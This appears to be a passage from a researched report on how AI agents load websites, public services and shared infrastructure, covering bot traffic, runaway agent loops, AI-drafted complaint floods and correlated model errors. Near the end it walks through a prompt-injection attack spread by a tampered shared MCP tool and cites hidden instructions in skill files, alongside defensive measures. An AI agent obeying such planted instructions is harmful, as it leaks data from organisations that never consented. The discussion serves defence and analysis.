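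The figure also covers only page requests on Cloudflare's network, which serves about a fifth of the web. A person's browser loads images and scripts along with each page, and many bots skip these. That may be why bots made up only 35.2% of all web traffic in June, a Cloudflare figure that appears in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). June may not have been the first time bots requested more pages than people. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that non-AI bots alone did so at the start of 2025, and the security company Thales dates the crossover to 2023.

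Much of the crawling gathers training data. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, covers crawlers whose purpose the company can identify. In June 2026, 52% of these crawlers' requests were for AI training. More than 36% came from crawlers that combine search, training and agent use, and site owners cannot tell which purpose a given visit served.

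*The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (HUMAN Security, 2026) found that traffic from agents and agentic browsers, which click links and fill in forms for a user, grew by 7,851%, or roughly 80-fold, in 2025. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, says this growth started from a very low base. In December, agents still accounted for only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic on its customers' sites, compared with 74% for training crawlers and 24% for programs that fetch live information for AI products.

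Growth continued in 2026. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, another bot-protection company, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" between July and September, 41.5% more than in the previous quarter. DataDome uses the term loosely to include crawlers, and two Meta crawlers made half of those requests. Agentic browsers made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September, when Meta released its Muse agent to everyone. Even the September figure was less than 1% of that quarter's average monthly AI traffic.

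*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), an independent study, logged uninvited visits to the researchers' own web servers from January to May 2026. It found crawlers, scrapers and security scanners, but no clear match with any of the web agents it had studied. People have little reason to send agents to a research server, so this is little evidence about busy commercial sites. All these counts can also miss agents that look like ordinary browsers. The evidence supports fast growth in agent traffic from a small share, but Cloudflare's 57.5% does not measure that traffic.

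### Outages, costs and lost visitors

GitHub has the best-documented capacity problem. In October 2025 it began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it was preparing for 30 times its existing scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. GitHub (2026) reported nine incidents that degraded its services in May and attributed its rapid traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic development. GitHub's August report (2026) listed five more incidents. The company was also moving its systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud at the time, and some of the incidents may have come from that move rather than from agents.

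Smaller sites may notice the cost before they have an outage. Most busy sites keep ready-made copies of popular pages in a *cache*, and their main server handles only the requests that the cache can't answer. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites an experiment in which researchers added AI traffic to a caching system. The share of requests that missed the cache doubled when AI made up a quarter of the traffic, and tripled when it made up all of it. If a site's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, its main server does twice as much work for the same total number of requests, and the owner pays for that work whether or not the visitors buy anything.

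Sites may also lose human visitors. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. This doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, but people who get an answer from an AI have less reason to visit the site it came from.

Cloudflare also tracks how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends back. *terms.txt* (2026) reports ratios for Anthropic of about 70,900 in June 2025, 4,600 in June 2026 and below 2,000 in July 2026. The last drop came as Anthropic split its crawling among separate bots, so it may not mean that sites gained visitors.

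How agents affect a site's income depends on how the site makes money. In HUMAN Security's data, 77% of agents' activity was on product and search pages and 2.3% was at checkout. A shop can profit from an agent that browses heavily if the agent sometimes buys something. A news site that relies on advertising earns nothing when an agent reads an article.

### Loops and unexpected bills

Agents can also overload each other or run up costs for their own users. An ordinary program often crashes when something unexpected happens, whereas an agent tends to try again in another way. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, explains that each retry costs more than the last because the model rereads all its earlier attempts. If every attempt adds 100 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens on the tenth attempt and 5,500 across all ten.

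Two agents can keep triggering each other in the same way. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a market-research system at a company called GetOnStack that normally cost $127 a week. Its agents got into an endless conversation that nobody noticed for 11 days, and costs reached $47,000 over four weeks, compared with $508 at the usual rate. In tianpan.co's account of the incident, *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (2026), the monitoring screens looked healthy because the number of tasks one agent sent rose together with the number the other received.

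Many websites repeat this story, but *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it to a single post on Medium. The retellings disagree on details. In one, the agents keep asking each other for clarification, and in another each insists that the task belongs to the other. GetOnStack has since started building a platform with safeguards for such systems, so it benefits from the publicity. The mechanism is believable, but the company is the only source for the amount.

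A chief executive told Fortune (2026) that one of his agents had run up a bill of about $1,000 over a weekend. Uber had spent its entire annual AI budget by April 2026, according to Cockroach Labs, a database company. The cause was wider use by staff rather than a runaway loop. The share of Uber's 5,000 engineers using Claude Code had risen from 32% to 84% in a few months, at a cost of $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month.

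### Retries that arrive together

Retries do the most damage when many agents make them at once. Suppose a booking service can handle 2,000 requests a second, and it fails briefly while 10,000 agents are waiting. If they all retry one second later, the service can answer at most 2,000. The other 8,000 retry together a second after that, along with any new customers. Agents built on the same framework may well share the same default delay, which makes simultaneous retries more likely.

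The standard remedy is for each client to double its delay after every failure and add a random amount. The random amount is needed because agents that fail at the same time would otherwise retry at the same time. If the 10,000 agents spread their retries at random over ten seconds, the service receives about 1,000 a second and can answer them all.

This works only if developers build it into their agents, since a website can request a delay but can't enforce it. An agent may also bypass its own delay by accident. If it rewords a failed request or tries a different page, its software may treat this as a new call and start counting again from zero.

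### Limits on requests and spending

A site can protect itself with a *rate limit*, which caps the number of requests a visitor may make in a given time, but it can be hard to decide who counts as one visitor. Muse works from Meta's cloud, and in DataDome's sample 99.3% of its requests came from data-centre infrastructure rather than users' own devices. A limit of 60 requests a minute is generous for one person but would stop a service that acts for thousands. According to Rijo, Cloudflare now gives sites a scrambled user ID for some agents, so that they can block one abusive user without blocking the agent's other users.

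Bots can also ignore instructions or lie about who they are. Kim and colleagues, cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, found that AI search crawlers rarely check `robots.txt`, the file in which a site states what bots may visit. HUMAN Security found that many requests claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity did not come from those companies' systems. Signed requests, as in Web Bot Auth, would expose these false claims. Stricter filters also obstruct people. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot detectors wrongly obstructed 7 to 15% of real traffic.

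Agents' owners can also set a *hop limit*, which caps how many times agents may pass a task on. With a limit of two, the trip planner's request would produce 12 calls instead of 120. Ordinary code can enforce the limit within one company. When a task passes between companies, every agent has to pass the count along, and an agent that starts a new task resets the count.

A spending limit would have contained the cost of the GetOnStack loop, since a cap of $500 a week allows at most $2,000 in four weeks. But the limit has to cover the whole job, because if the trip planner and the 120 calls it causes each get a separate $10 budget, the total can still reach $1,210.

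A spending cap also has to work in real time. A user of Google's Deep Research Max reported on the company's developer forum that the agent had looped for more than 92 hours despite a cap of €8 (*Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*). The system listed the job as failed and showed no charges, so he had no reason to step in. This is one person's account, but any cap that relies on delayed billing data could fail in the same way. A spending cap also does little to protect the websites an agent visits, because fetching a page costs the agent's owner almost nothing.

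### Caches and interfaces for agents

Sites can reduce the computing each request takes instead of refusing it. Caching works well when many agents request the same page, but not when each requests something different or needs a live price. AI companies can also keep their own copies of pages and share them among users, which reduces the load on the website but may give users an old version. Sharing could also expose one user's private page to another, although *Fetch, Read, Reuse* tested AI search agents for this with personalised links and found no leak.

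Crawlers would make fewer repeat visits if they had better hints about when pages change. OpenAI already pays for such hints, Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince says in Southern (2026), *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. They should help most with pages that rarely change.

A site can also offer agents a separate interface, such as an MCP server or a plain-text version of its pages. An airline could return 50 fares in one short table, so an agent would not have to open 50 pages. Companies have a reason to build these interfaces. Osmonbekov notes that, according to Stripe, agents already issue 70% of the commands that fetch data through Stripe's programming interface. But easier access could attract more requests. If each request takes a tenth of the work but agents send twenty times as many, the load doubles.

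### Payment per request

Charging for each request gives an agent's owner a reason to send fewer. Card fees used to make this impractical because collecting a very small payment cost more than the payment itself. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a Cloudflare service that will let sites charge through x402, an open payment protocol. Payments will be in *stablecoins*, digital tokens whose value usually tracks a currency such as the dollar. Examples include a few cents for a web search and $0.99 for a support case, charged only if the agent resolves it.

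Small charges per request can add up enough to discourage heavy use. If each search cost three cents, the 20 searches behind one research question would cost 60 cents, and the user might prefer an agent that needs only five. But the trip planner's 120 calls would cost only 12 cents at a tenth of a cent each, which few people would notice.

Cloudflare opened a waiting list for the service in July 2026. In August it announced wallets for agents and extended paid access from crawlers to any caller, as Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes another scheme, in beta since September, in which AI companies pay for publishers' content based on their own reports of how they use it, so the scheme depends on those reports being honest.

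Charging agents for access also has weaknesses. An agent that passes for a human visitor can avoid the charge, so the site still has to detect bots. An agent stuck in a loop would run up charges for site access as well as for its model. A price that large AI companies barely notice could shut out a student running an agent at home. Some services can't charge for access because they have to accept requests from anyone.

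## Overload of public bodies and volunteer reviewers

Courts and councils generally have to deal with everyone who writes to them. They have coped partly because writing to them was hard work. Someone who wanted to challenge a refused benefit had to learn the rules, write a letter and meet a deadline, and many people gave up. A chatbot now does most of this in minutes, but an official still has to read the letter, check its claims and reply.

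AI can even increase the official's share of the work. Scully and Henderson (2026) report in *Building the Canals Before the Flood* that the lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives now spend longer cleaning up AI-written text from members' staff than drafting from scratch.

Readers also used to be able to learn something about a sender from the effort put into a message. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* cites a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%, while the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 51%. Employers started to rely more on applicants' work history. An official who receives a well-written complaint from a stranger usually has no such record to check.

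### How a small surge becomes a long wait

A standard formula for a single queue shows how quickly delays grow as an office approaches its limit:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Time in the system runs from a case's arrival to its completion. For an office that can handle 100 cases a day, the formula gives these results:

| Arrivals per day | Average time per case |
|---|---|
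| 90 | A tenth of a day |
| 95 | A fifth of a day |
| 99 | A full day |
| 105 | No stable average: the backlog grows by five cases a day |

The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, and that the time each one takes also varies at random. Queues form even below the limit because more cases arrive in some hours than in others. If 99 identical cases arrived at even intervals, nobody would wait. Campaigns make cases arrive in tighter bunches than they would by chance, so real waits after a public appeal are likely to be longer than the formula predicts.

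Longer requests have the same effect as more requests. If each request takes 10% more time to handle, the office's capacity falls from 100 a day to 91. With 90 arriving each day, the average time from arrival to completion then rises from a tenth of a day to more than a day.

A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. At 105 arrivals a day, the office would be 1,250 cases behind after a working year of 250 days. If arrivals then fell to 90 a day, it would need 125 working days to clear the backlog.

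### Eighty-four possible cases

*Agentic flooding* is a surge in demand that strains a service because AI has made requests easy to produce. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions. They count chatbots with tools such as web search as agents, so most of the cases involve less autonomy than the name implies. In 87% of the cases, the main cause was that language models made text easy to generate, and people usually did the rest of the process themselves.

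Schmitz and colleagues saw no clear evidence yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own. Such agents would be hard to notice, because officials can often recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but can't tell whether a person or an agent filled in a short form.

The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from tax to public consultations. For each combination, a language model with web search proposed services that might be affected, 2,288 in total. Further model calls gathered evidence on the candidates and criticised it, and Schmitz made the final decisions. A case had to meet three conditions:

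- AI could plausibly make this kind of request easier.
- An official statement or another good source showed a matching change in demand.
- The public body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than 4% of the candidates met all three criteria, mostly because nobody had publicly attributed a surge to AI. Government officials made the link in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources, such as news outlets, made it in the other 26. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50; both changes occurred in 42.

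Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many sources to have independently made the same mistake. But officials read the same news about AI, and an office with a backlog has a reason to blame something outside its control. Only 25 cases include figures for the number of requests over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT.

Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose 20-fold, from 330,000 in 2018 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to *When AI meets weaponized incompetence* (Beckett, 2026). *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that they rose fivefold after 2022. Complaints had therefore already roughly quadrupled by the time ChatGPT appeared.

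Schmitz and colleagues accept that their data can't show how often public bodies are flooded with requests, or how much of any surge AI caused. The cases are good evidence that AI-written text is reaching many kinds of public office, but much weaker evidence of how many extra requests AI has led to.

### Court filings, complaints and a go-kart track

US federal courts provide better evidence because their records go back much further. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) examined civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, in 89 court districts. From 2005 to 2022, the share with at least one party acting without a lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. In the 2025 financial year it was about 17%. That year there were 62% more of these cases than in 2019, and 3% fewer cases in which every party had a lawyer.

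The increase was largest in types of lawsuit that need a lot of drafting, where a chatbot would help most. The study doesn't identify which litigants used AI, but a general rise in disputes would not easily explain this pattern after 17 stable years.

British evidence relies more on staff impressions. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* summarises a *Guardian* report from November 2026 in which a Labour MP's caseworker estimated that AI was involved in about half the emails her office received. Local government lawyers said complaints that once filled two pages were often ten times longer, and some reached 200 pages. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that social services at Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales also noticed more complaints that were probably written with AI.

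Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. The effect of a 5% rise depends on how much spare capacity an office has. In the queue example, a 5% rise from 95 cases a day would lengthen the average time from a fifth of a day to four days.

Local Government Lawyer reports that requests to UK government bodies rose from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to more than 24,000 in 2025. It says the increase may be linked to AI, but the proportion of requests written with AI is uncertain.

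In Sydney, the council refused to let Hyper Karting, a go-kart track in a multi-storey car park, stay open for two more years because it wanted the parking spaces back. The operators asked supporters for help on social media. Scully and Henderson report that the supporters, with AI's help, made 3,682 submissions, compared with a previous record of 800. City of Sydney's *Section 8.2 Review of Determination* (2026) confirms that the matter was due before the Local Planning Panel on 6 May, but the submission count comes from Scully and Henderson.

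The operators boasted that the submissions contained 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. The average submission was only 94 words long. At 250 words a minute, one person could read them all in 23 hours, so the 45 days must include other work or be an exaggeration. The track had welcomed more than 500,000 visitors since 2021, according to Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back*. Fewer than 1% of them would have had to write, so the number of submissions does not suggest the fake grassroots support that AI swarms create.

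### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues propose a *risk matrix* that separates how likely a service is to be flooded from how much damage a flood would do. Its main factors are:

| A flood is more likely if... | A flood does more damage if... |
|---|---|
| Agents are capable and widely available | Staff have to process each case by hand |
| Agents can easily use the service's website or inbox | The law requires a full response to every request |
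| Requests used to take a lot of effort | Budgets assume that few eligible people will apply |
| A successful request is worth a lot to the applicant | Each success is expensive, or leads to further proceedings |

Court claims have most of these features. A claim can be worth thousands, a judge has to consider it, and the need for legal knowledge used to keep many people from filing one. Some of the most serious cases in the dataset were in German social courts, which rule on benefits. Caseloads rose by 55% in 2025 at some of these courts, which largely attributed the increase to AI. Some letters to the courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

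Tax returns are also complicated and can bring a refund, but each person files only one a year, which limits how far demand can grow. Objections to property valuations in the Netherlands had no such limit and were among the more serious cases.

Schmitz and colleagues built the matrix from theory, earlier surges and their own data. They have not checked whether the services with high scores are the ones that get overloaded, so the matrix is more a checklist than a tested forecast. Most of the effects they have found so far were moderate, such as overworked staff and requests for more money.

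### Volunteers who review code

Volunteers who maintain open-source software face the same imbalance, but without a public body's staff or budget. Anyone can report a bug or propose a change to a project's code, known as a *pull request*. Narayanan includes pull requests among 50 kinds of interaction that AI has made much easier to start. The list also includes academic papers and grant proposals, which depend on expert reviewers too.

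Сизов reports that low-quality AI-written reports also swamped companies that pay outsiders to find security flaws in 2025. Those companies can at least pay someone to sort the reports. A volunteer who has five hours a week for a project and needs half an hour to check each report can check only ten. An eleventh creates a backlog, and a chatbot may have written it in less than a minute.

Better models would only partly solve this, because confirming a correct report and fixing the problem also take time. Unlike courts, volunteers can stop accepting reports from strangers, but then they may miss a real security flaw, and newcomers lose a common way to join the project.

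### Fees, identity checks and limits

Governments had responded to the surge in 56% of the 84 cases, usually with small measures such as guidance on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made requests harder to submit in 14 and changed the service in 13.

A fee is quick to introduce where a payment system already exists. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. A fee can work even if it deters few people. In the queue example, cutting arrivals from 105 to 95 a day stops the backlog from growing and brings the average time per request to a fifth of a day. But a $30 fee may stop a poor applicant with a strong case while leaving a rich one with a weak case unaffected. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places.

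*Identity checks* let an office limit how many requests each person makes without charging a fee. They would stop one person from posing as a thousand, but they wouldn't have reduced the Sydney submissions if each came from a different supporter. They also exclude people who can't prove who they are online. Cruder limits are easier to impose. For example, Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some consultation submissions, which can also shut out other people who share an address.

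None of these measures shortens a 200-page complaint, so some British bodies have set word limits or required fixed templates, 凤凰网 reports. The law firm CMS, in *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, similarly suggests setting clear limits on the size and frequency of correspondence and asking complainants to clarify what they want. A word limit is fairer than a fee in one respect, because rich and poor people alike can use a chatbot to shorten a letter. But a complicated case may not fit, so staff need to be able to make exceptions.

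The mildest measure is to ask people to check what the chatbot wrote. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reports in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that some AI-generated requests misquote the law. Its *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* offers wording for public bodies' websites that asks requesters to make sure the final text reflects what they need to know. Adding this wording costs almost nothing, but it won't influence someone who wants to cause trouble.

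Schmitz and colleagues expect added friction to contain most floods because it has done so in earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns. They did not measure how well it worked in their own cases. Some kinds of friction will lose their effect, as the image puzzles that websites use to block bots already have.

### Simpler procedures and AI triage

An office can also make each case quicker to handle. A form with separate boxes for the date, the decision and the reason for the appeal is easier to process than a long letter, and software can check parts of it. Where the government already knows that somebody qualifies for a benefit, it can pay without an application. These changes help applicants too, but they can take years and often need new laws. All 13 redesigns in the dataset were small, such as a South Korean service for checking that the case numbers in court documents are real.

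mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends turning benefits that go to one person at a time into shared ones. With information requests, for example, an office could publish a document that many people ask for, so that nobody has to request it again.

*AI triage* means using AI to sort, summarise or route incoming requests before a person deals with them. It is much quicker to set up than a redesign. Wiltshire Council was considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. Brazil's benefits agency responded partly by improving its detection of fake medical certificates made with AI. If the example office received 105 cases a day, using triage to raise its daily capacity from 100 to 110 would help as much as a fee that deterred ten people, without charging anyone.

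Summaries written by software can omit what matters. Suppose a 200-page complaint about a care home repeats a grievance about parking, but mentions on page 140 that a resident has stopped receiving her medicine. A summary could report the main theme accurately and still leave out the medicine. Staff should therefore check a sample of summaries against the full text, including some that the software marked as routine.

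For consultations, Scully and Henderson recommend software that groups similar submissions and looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters with the same message would then count as one view held by one group. Sending more copies would be pointless, but the public body would also learn little about how many people hold a view. A campaign could still invent people with varied backgrounds, as AI swarms do, so the method depends on good checks of who sent each submission. RadicalxChange, which published their article, promotes such tools.

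### Claims that paperwork used to suppress

Many of the extra requests may come from people who already had a good case. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that states often make processes difficult deliberately to ration demand. The government saves money when people give up on benefits they are entitled to, but this hurts those with the least time, confidence or education. mySociety warns that new barriers could recreate this rationing without anyone considering whether it is fair.

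Court records give the argument some support. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites figures showing that 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013. Low-income people make up a large share of those who represent themselves, and most of them have never learned the skills that court procedures require.

The recent rise in federal filings by people without lawyers doesn't seem to come mainly from people dropping their lawyers. According to *The New Pro Se* (2026), plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before AI tools became widespread and 6,423 afterwards, an increase of 2,271. Filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by only 1,017. Even if that entire fall came from people replacing their lawyers with chatbots, it would explain less than half of the increase.

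New cases aren't necessarily good ones, however. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves claimants' chances in the German social courts. But the number of successful claims matters as well as the success rate. Suppose a court used to receive 1,000 claims and uphold 300, and now receives 1,550. If it still upholds 30%, 465 people win, and paperwork had probably been keeping many of the additional 165 from money they were owed. If it still upholds only 300, the extra 550 claims have created work for the court and false hope for claimants. Courts could publish these figures without knowing who used AI, and the figures would be a better basis for a new fee than the length of the queue.

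### When AI answers AI

Beckett, who often asks EU institutions for documents, is building an agent that will draft requests, send them by email, count the working days until each deadline and classify the replies. If an institution refuses or doesn't reply, the agent will draft an appeal and later a complaint to the EU Ombudsman, the body that investigates poor administration. He approves everything it sends. A full request takes him a couple of days of work, and he expects it to take less than an hour with the agent. It cost him about €50 to start building it.

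Few applicants seem to have such agents yet. First requests to the European Commission fell from 6,938 in 2024 to 6,434 in 2025, although appeals after a refusal rose from 641 to 697. The Ombudsman handled 54% more complaints in 2025 and attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest people complain to it.

Beckett worries that if the Commission automates its side too, one AI could write a refusal, another could appeal it, and the first could reject the appeal, all at almost no cost. He also points out that a model trained on past decisions would learn to repeat past refusals. The exchange could look like a careful legal process, with long arguments and correct deadlines, even though no official had considered whether the public should see the document.

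Many countries restrict automated decisions by government, but a rule that a person must approve each one may not be enough. An official who must approve 100 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which is too little to read a long appeal, let alone disagree with the draft. AI can safely do more of the work when the answer is yes and little is at stake, for example when releasing a document that is already public. For refusals, the official needs enough time to read the request and write down the main reason before seeing the AI's draft. That would limit how many refusals an office could issue in a day and give it a reason to grant straightforward requests sooner.

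## How failures spread through shared models, tools and signals

Some failures can reach many organisations at once because their agents rely on the same model, tool or prices, whereas a flood of letters mainly hurts the office that receives it. *Systemic risk* is the risk of harm that arises from such connections and nobody can trace to one faulty agent. The term comes from finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of a whole market.

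Connections between agents can make errors more harmful even if no single agent makes more of them. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent that reads the same supplier's price list every morning, and each agent misreads one list in 100. If the agents err independently, about ten companies have a problem on a typical day. If they all run on one model and misread the same lists, all 1,000 companies have a problem on one day in 100, and none do on the other days. The average number of errors is the same, but the supplier can sort out ten wrong orders much more easily than 1,000.

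### How researchers classify the risks

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination happens between agents with the same goals, conflict happens between agents with different goals, and collusion happens when agents cooperate at someone else's expense. The report also describes seven risk factors, such as network effects and destabilising dynamics, and illustrates them with case studies.

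Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS sort the risks by what happens to the system as a whole in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). They list 17 risks in seven categories, including poor communication, misuse of shared resources and agents leaving a system they no longer trust. They took the risks from earlier research and two scenarios of their own, so the list shows what could go wrong but not how often it does.

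To choose a safeguard, it is more useful to know what the agents share:

| What agents share | What has happened | What is still a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Models make the same errors in tests | One fault in a model disrupts many companies at once |
| A tool or registry | Attackers have targeted agents' add-ons | One tampered server affects agents at dozens of organisations |
| A price, score or other signal | Older trading and pricing programs have moved markets | Agents built on language models do the same |

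In March 2026, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), described structural risks from agents as mostly theoretical.

### When agents share a model

Companies often use one model to check another's work, which catches a mistake only if the checker does not make it too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

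both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker errs 10% of the time, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Both checkers wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

Two of these correlations are averages from real models. Gorbett and colleagues found 0.25 among 15 models with downloadable weights that judged whether statements were true. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced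 fewer than one such question on average.

Kohli calculates that, at a correlation of 0.39, the nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes: 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. Adding models hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth about two votes in a separate test where the models picked the better of two answers.

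Models bought from two different developers can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models and models from the same developer were especially likely to share errors. On one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a link between them.

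The tests do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably make fewer errors, but if accurate models tend to make the same errors, a second model may be less likely to catch the errors that remain.

### How much it helps to mix models

Reid and colleagues recommend using different models, especially where one evaluates another. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest the benefit is small. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly.

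By the formula, if two checkers each err 10% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the new checker errs 15% of the time, that rate goes back up to 4.3%. A company should therefore not accept a much less accurate checker just because it comes from another developer.

It can also ask each checker about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one, so this test can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. It misses cases where both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two checkers share ten errors, and the test reveals six of them.

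A check written in ordinary code is likely to be more independent than a second language model. For the price list, a simple rule could hold any order in which a price has doubled overnight. A company can add such checks to its own agents, but it usually can't find out which models other companies' agents use, so it may not know how much of its market would fail together.

### When many organisations depend on one tool

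Agents also share the tools they reach through MCP. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and estimated their use from download counts. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of use. A faulty tool can therefore do more damage than when agents mostly used tools that only looked things up.

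More of these tools also have a common origin. AI authorship rose from 6% of new servers in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Among all servers, 28% showed signs of AI assistance, and Claude Code helped write 69% of those, or about 19% of the total. A mistake that one coding agent tends to repeat could therefore appear in many tools from unconnected publishers, though a common origin doesn't make the tools unsafe.

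*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live MCP servers and found that 41.6% disappeared between two checks about three days apart, so agents that depend on such servers can fail without any attack. Of the servers the study audited, 91.8% did not use the common login standard OAuth. A public tool that only looks up the weather may not need a login, but the study also found 687 tools that could run commands on a computer and had no access controls.

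Reid and colleagues imagine an attack that spreads through a shared server. Agents from many organisations use the server, which is popular and run by volunteers, for services such as market data and translation. An attacker tampers with one of its tools so that it still returns the expected data but adds instructions, such as a request to send a copy of the agent's working information elsewhere. Some agents obey. Others summarise the response for a colleague's or partner's agent and include the instructions in the summary. Within hours, the instructions have reached dozens of organisations that have no business relationship.

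Parts of this chain have already occurred. Reid and colleagues cite research by Qu and colleagues, who hid instructions in the documentation of "skills", add-on packages that teach agents new tasks. The instructions regularly got past the defences of four major agent frameworks. The public record of software vulnerabilities also includes real incidents. Another assessment found 506 attempts to plant instructions on Moltbook within 72 hours, but did not count how many succeeded. The full spread from one server through dozens of organisations is still hypothetical.

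### Signed tools and untrusted output

Publishers can sign each release of a tool, just as a company can sign its Agent Card. A signature would expose a copy that an attacker altered after publication. It would not help if the publisher approved and signed a harmless-looking update from the attacker. A signature on the code also doesn't verify a remote server's responses, because the agent can't see which code produced them.

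Registries need a way to quickly withdraw a bad tool and tell its users, because checking a tool only when it is first listed isn't enough. On Moltbook, anyone could at one point edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become malicious after someone had checked it.

Agents can also treat whatever a tool returns as data, not as instructions. This is difficult for a language model because data and instructions both arrive as text. Ordinary code can enforce the rule when the expected answer has a fixed form. If an agent asks for a price, the code can pass on the number and discard everything else. But a translation or a legal text has to arrive as prose, and a contract may legitimately contain instructions such as "send notices to this address". For these cases, Reid and colleagues suggest that a separate agent with no permission to act should read the text and paraphrase it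 for the main agent.

An imperfect filter can still stop instructions from spreading between agents. Suppose each affected agent passes them to ten others, and 20% of those obey. Each affected agent then affects two more on average, and the number keeps growing. If a filter blocks 60% of the instructions, that average falls to 0.8 and the spread dies out. The filter is less effective against the original server, which can keep sending instructions directly to every connected agent until someone shuts it down or disconnects it.

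None of this protects an agent from false data. If a tampered tool reports a price of $13 instead of $31, the answer has the right form and contains no instructions. To notice the error, the agent would need a second source that gets its prices from somewhere else.

### When agents respond to changes they caused

Agents can also affect each other by changing something they all watch. Darius and colleagues illustrate this with a future electricity grid in which agents trade power for homes, energy companies and network operators. Their scenario develops as follows:

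1. A favourable forecast for renewable energy leads several trading agents to buy electricity contracts, which raises the price slightly.
2. Agents that follow price trends see the rise and buy too.
3. Industry news sites report the rising price, and agents that read the news treat this as another reason to buy.
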